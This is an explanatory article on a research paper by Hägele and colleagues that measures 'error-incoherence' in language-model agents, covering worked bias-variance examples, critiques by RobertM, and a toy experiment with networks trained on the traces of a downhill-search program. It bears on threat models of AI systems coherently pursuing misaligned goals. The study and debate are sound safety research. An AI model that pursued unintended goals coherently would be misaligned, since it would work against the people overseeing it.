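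For example, an agent writes a program 30 times, and 24 of the versions pass a particular test. Its pass rate is 0.8 and its error is 0.2. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore 0.8. A worse agent that passes only 3 times has an error of 0.9, a variance of 0.09 and an error-incoherence of 0.1. For a single pass-or-fail test, this measure always equals the pass rate, so an agent that succeeds more often is rated more incoherent.

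The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were current in the summer of 2025 but have since been overtaken. On science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate, so a difference in accuracy cannot easily explain the result.

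*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers the different explanation that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one. The critique argues that this effect could come from the questions rather than the models, and the experiment does not rule that out.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that in most experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and that the word "incoherence" misleads readers. In comments on the post, members of the research team disputed his count but conceded that the word had caused confusion. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship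 between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

The measure compares separate attempts, so it is little help in judging whether a model keeps to a plan within a single attempt. Suppose an agent has to arrange a holiday in Rome but books Lisbon on half its attempts and Prague on the other half, and carries out each plan perfectly. Its errors vary greatly even though it completes every plan it starts. Another agent that always gives up after booking the flight would have no variance in its errors.

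One experiment in the study comes closer to testing goal-directedness in systems trained only to predict. Hägele and colleagues wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function by taking small steps downhill. They recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each, then trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the next step as a string of digits. Each network then produced its own runs of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points, moving at each step according to its prediction.

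Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell faster than their variance, which Hägele and colleagues take to mean that the networks learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. But the networks always used the most probable digit, so chance played no part in their output. The variance arose because journeys from different starting points ended in different places. Suppose half the journeys started to the left of the lowest point and half to the right, and all of them stopped one unit short of it. The network's behaviour would be perfectly regular, but the average finishing point would be exactly correct, so all the error would count as variance.

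Hägele and colleagues also argue that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning and have to be trained to act like them. They point out that systems that optimise a fixed goal are extremely rare among all possible systems of the same general kind. RobertM answers in a post that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare. The team accepts this and replies that almost every useful property takes work to achieve. Language models learn grammar from training on grammatical text. Similarly, the small networks trained on the records of a goal-seeking program learned to head for the lowest point, even from new starting points. But their only input was their current position, so if the researchers had moved the lowest point, the networks would have kept heading for its old location.
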